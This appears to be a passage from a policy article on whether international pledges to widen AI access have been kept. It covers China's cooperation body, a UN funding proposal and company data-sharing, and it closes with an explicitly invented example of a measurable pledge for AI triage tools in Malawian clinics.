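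China's record is mixed. The World AI Cooperation Organization was still a proposal at the end of 2025 but has since been created. The scholars in China Daily call it "newly established". Beijing can use it to coordinate help, but its creation doesn't show that anyone has received any. A published list of courses and participants' countries would be enough to check whether China provided the 5,000 training places, but not whether the training was useful.

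The UN proposal has so far met with little success, although its $3 billion is only what the five American companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in about a day and a half. *From Divide to Delivery*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which already have money, make AI infrastructure a central part of what they finance. Those institutions mostly lend, however, so countries with high debts might have to refuse the money.

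At New Delhi, the companies promised to share anonymous data on how people use AI, which could help fill the gaps in the adoption figures. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already published such studies in 2025, so new releases should count as a result of the summit only if they add something new, such as regular figures for low-income countries.

The evidence doesn't show that donors broke most of these promises. Several are less than a year old, and a ministry can deliver a programme without publishing a good account of it. More fundamentally, most of the pledges are worded too loosely for anyone to show that they were broken.

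### A goal that others could check

Suppose Britain wanted to help clinics in Malawi and offered an AI tool in Chichewa that advises nurses when to send a patient to hospital. A typical pledge would be to "support inclusive access to AI in African health care". With invented figures, a version that others could check might read:

- **Baseline:** in March 2027, 20 of 400 public health centres use such a tool every week, and nurses make the right decision for 70 per cent of patients in a sample that doctors review.
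- **Target:** 240 centres use it every week, at least 150 of them rural, and nurses there make the right decision for 80 per cent of patients.
- **Date:** 31 December 2029, with results published each year.
- **Budget:** £9 million of new money, including £1 million for evaluation.
- **Responsible agency:** the British foreign ministry answers to parliament for the result, Malawi's health ministry runs the programme, and a Malawian university checks it for a fee that doesn't depend on the findings.

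The second half of the target matters because nurses could open the tool every week and learn nothing from it. The rural minimum stops officials from reaching 240 by choosing centres that already have good electricity and internet access. The university could test whether the tool caused any improvement by choosing at random which centres start first and comparing them with those still waiting.

The plan would also have to cover who pays for repairs and internet access after 2029. The government would have to risk embarrassment, because if the university counted 90 centres on the last day of 2029, the public would know that the programme had fallen 150 short.
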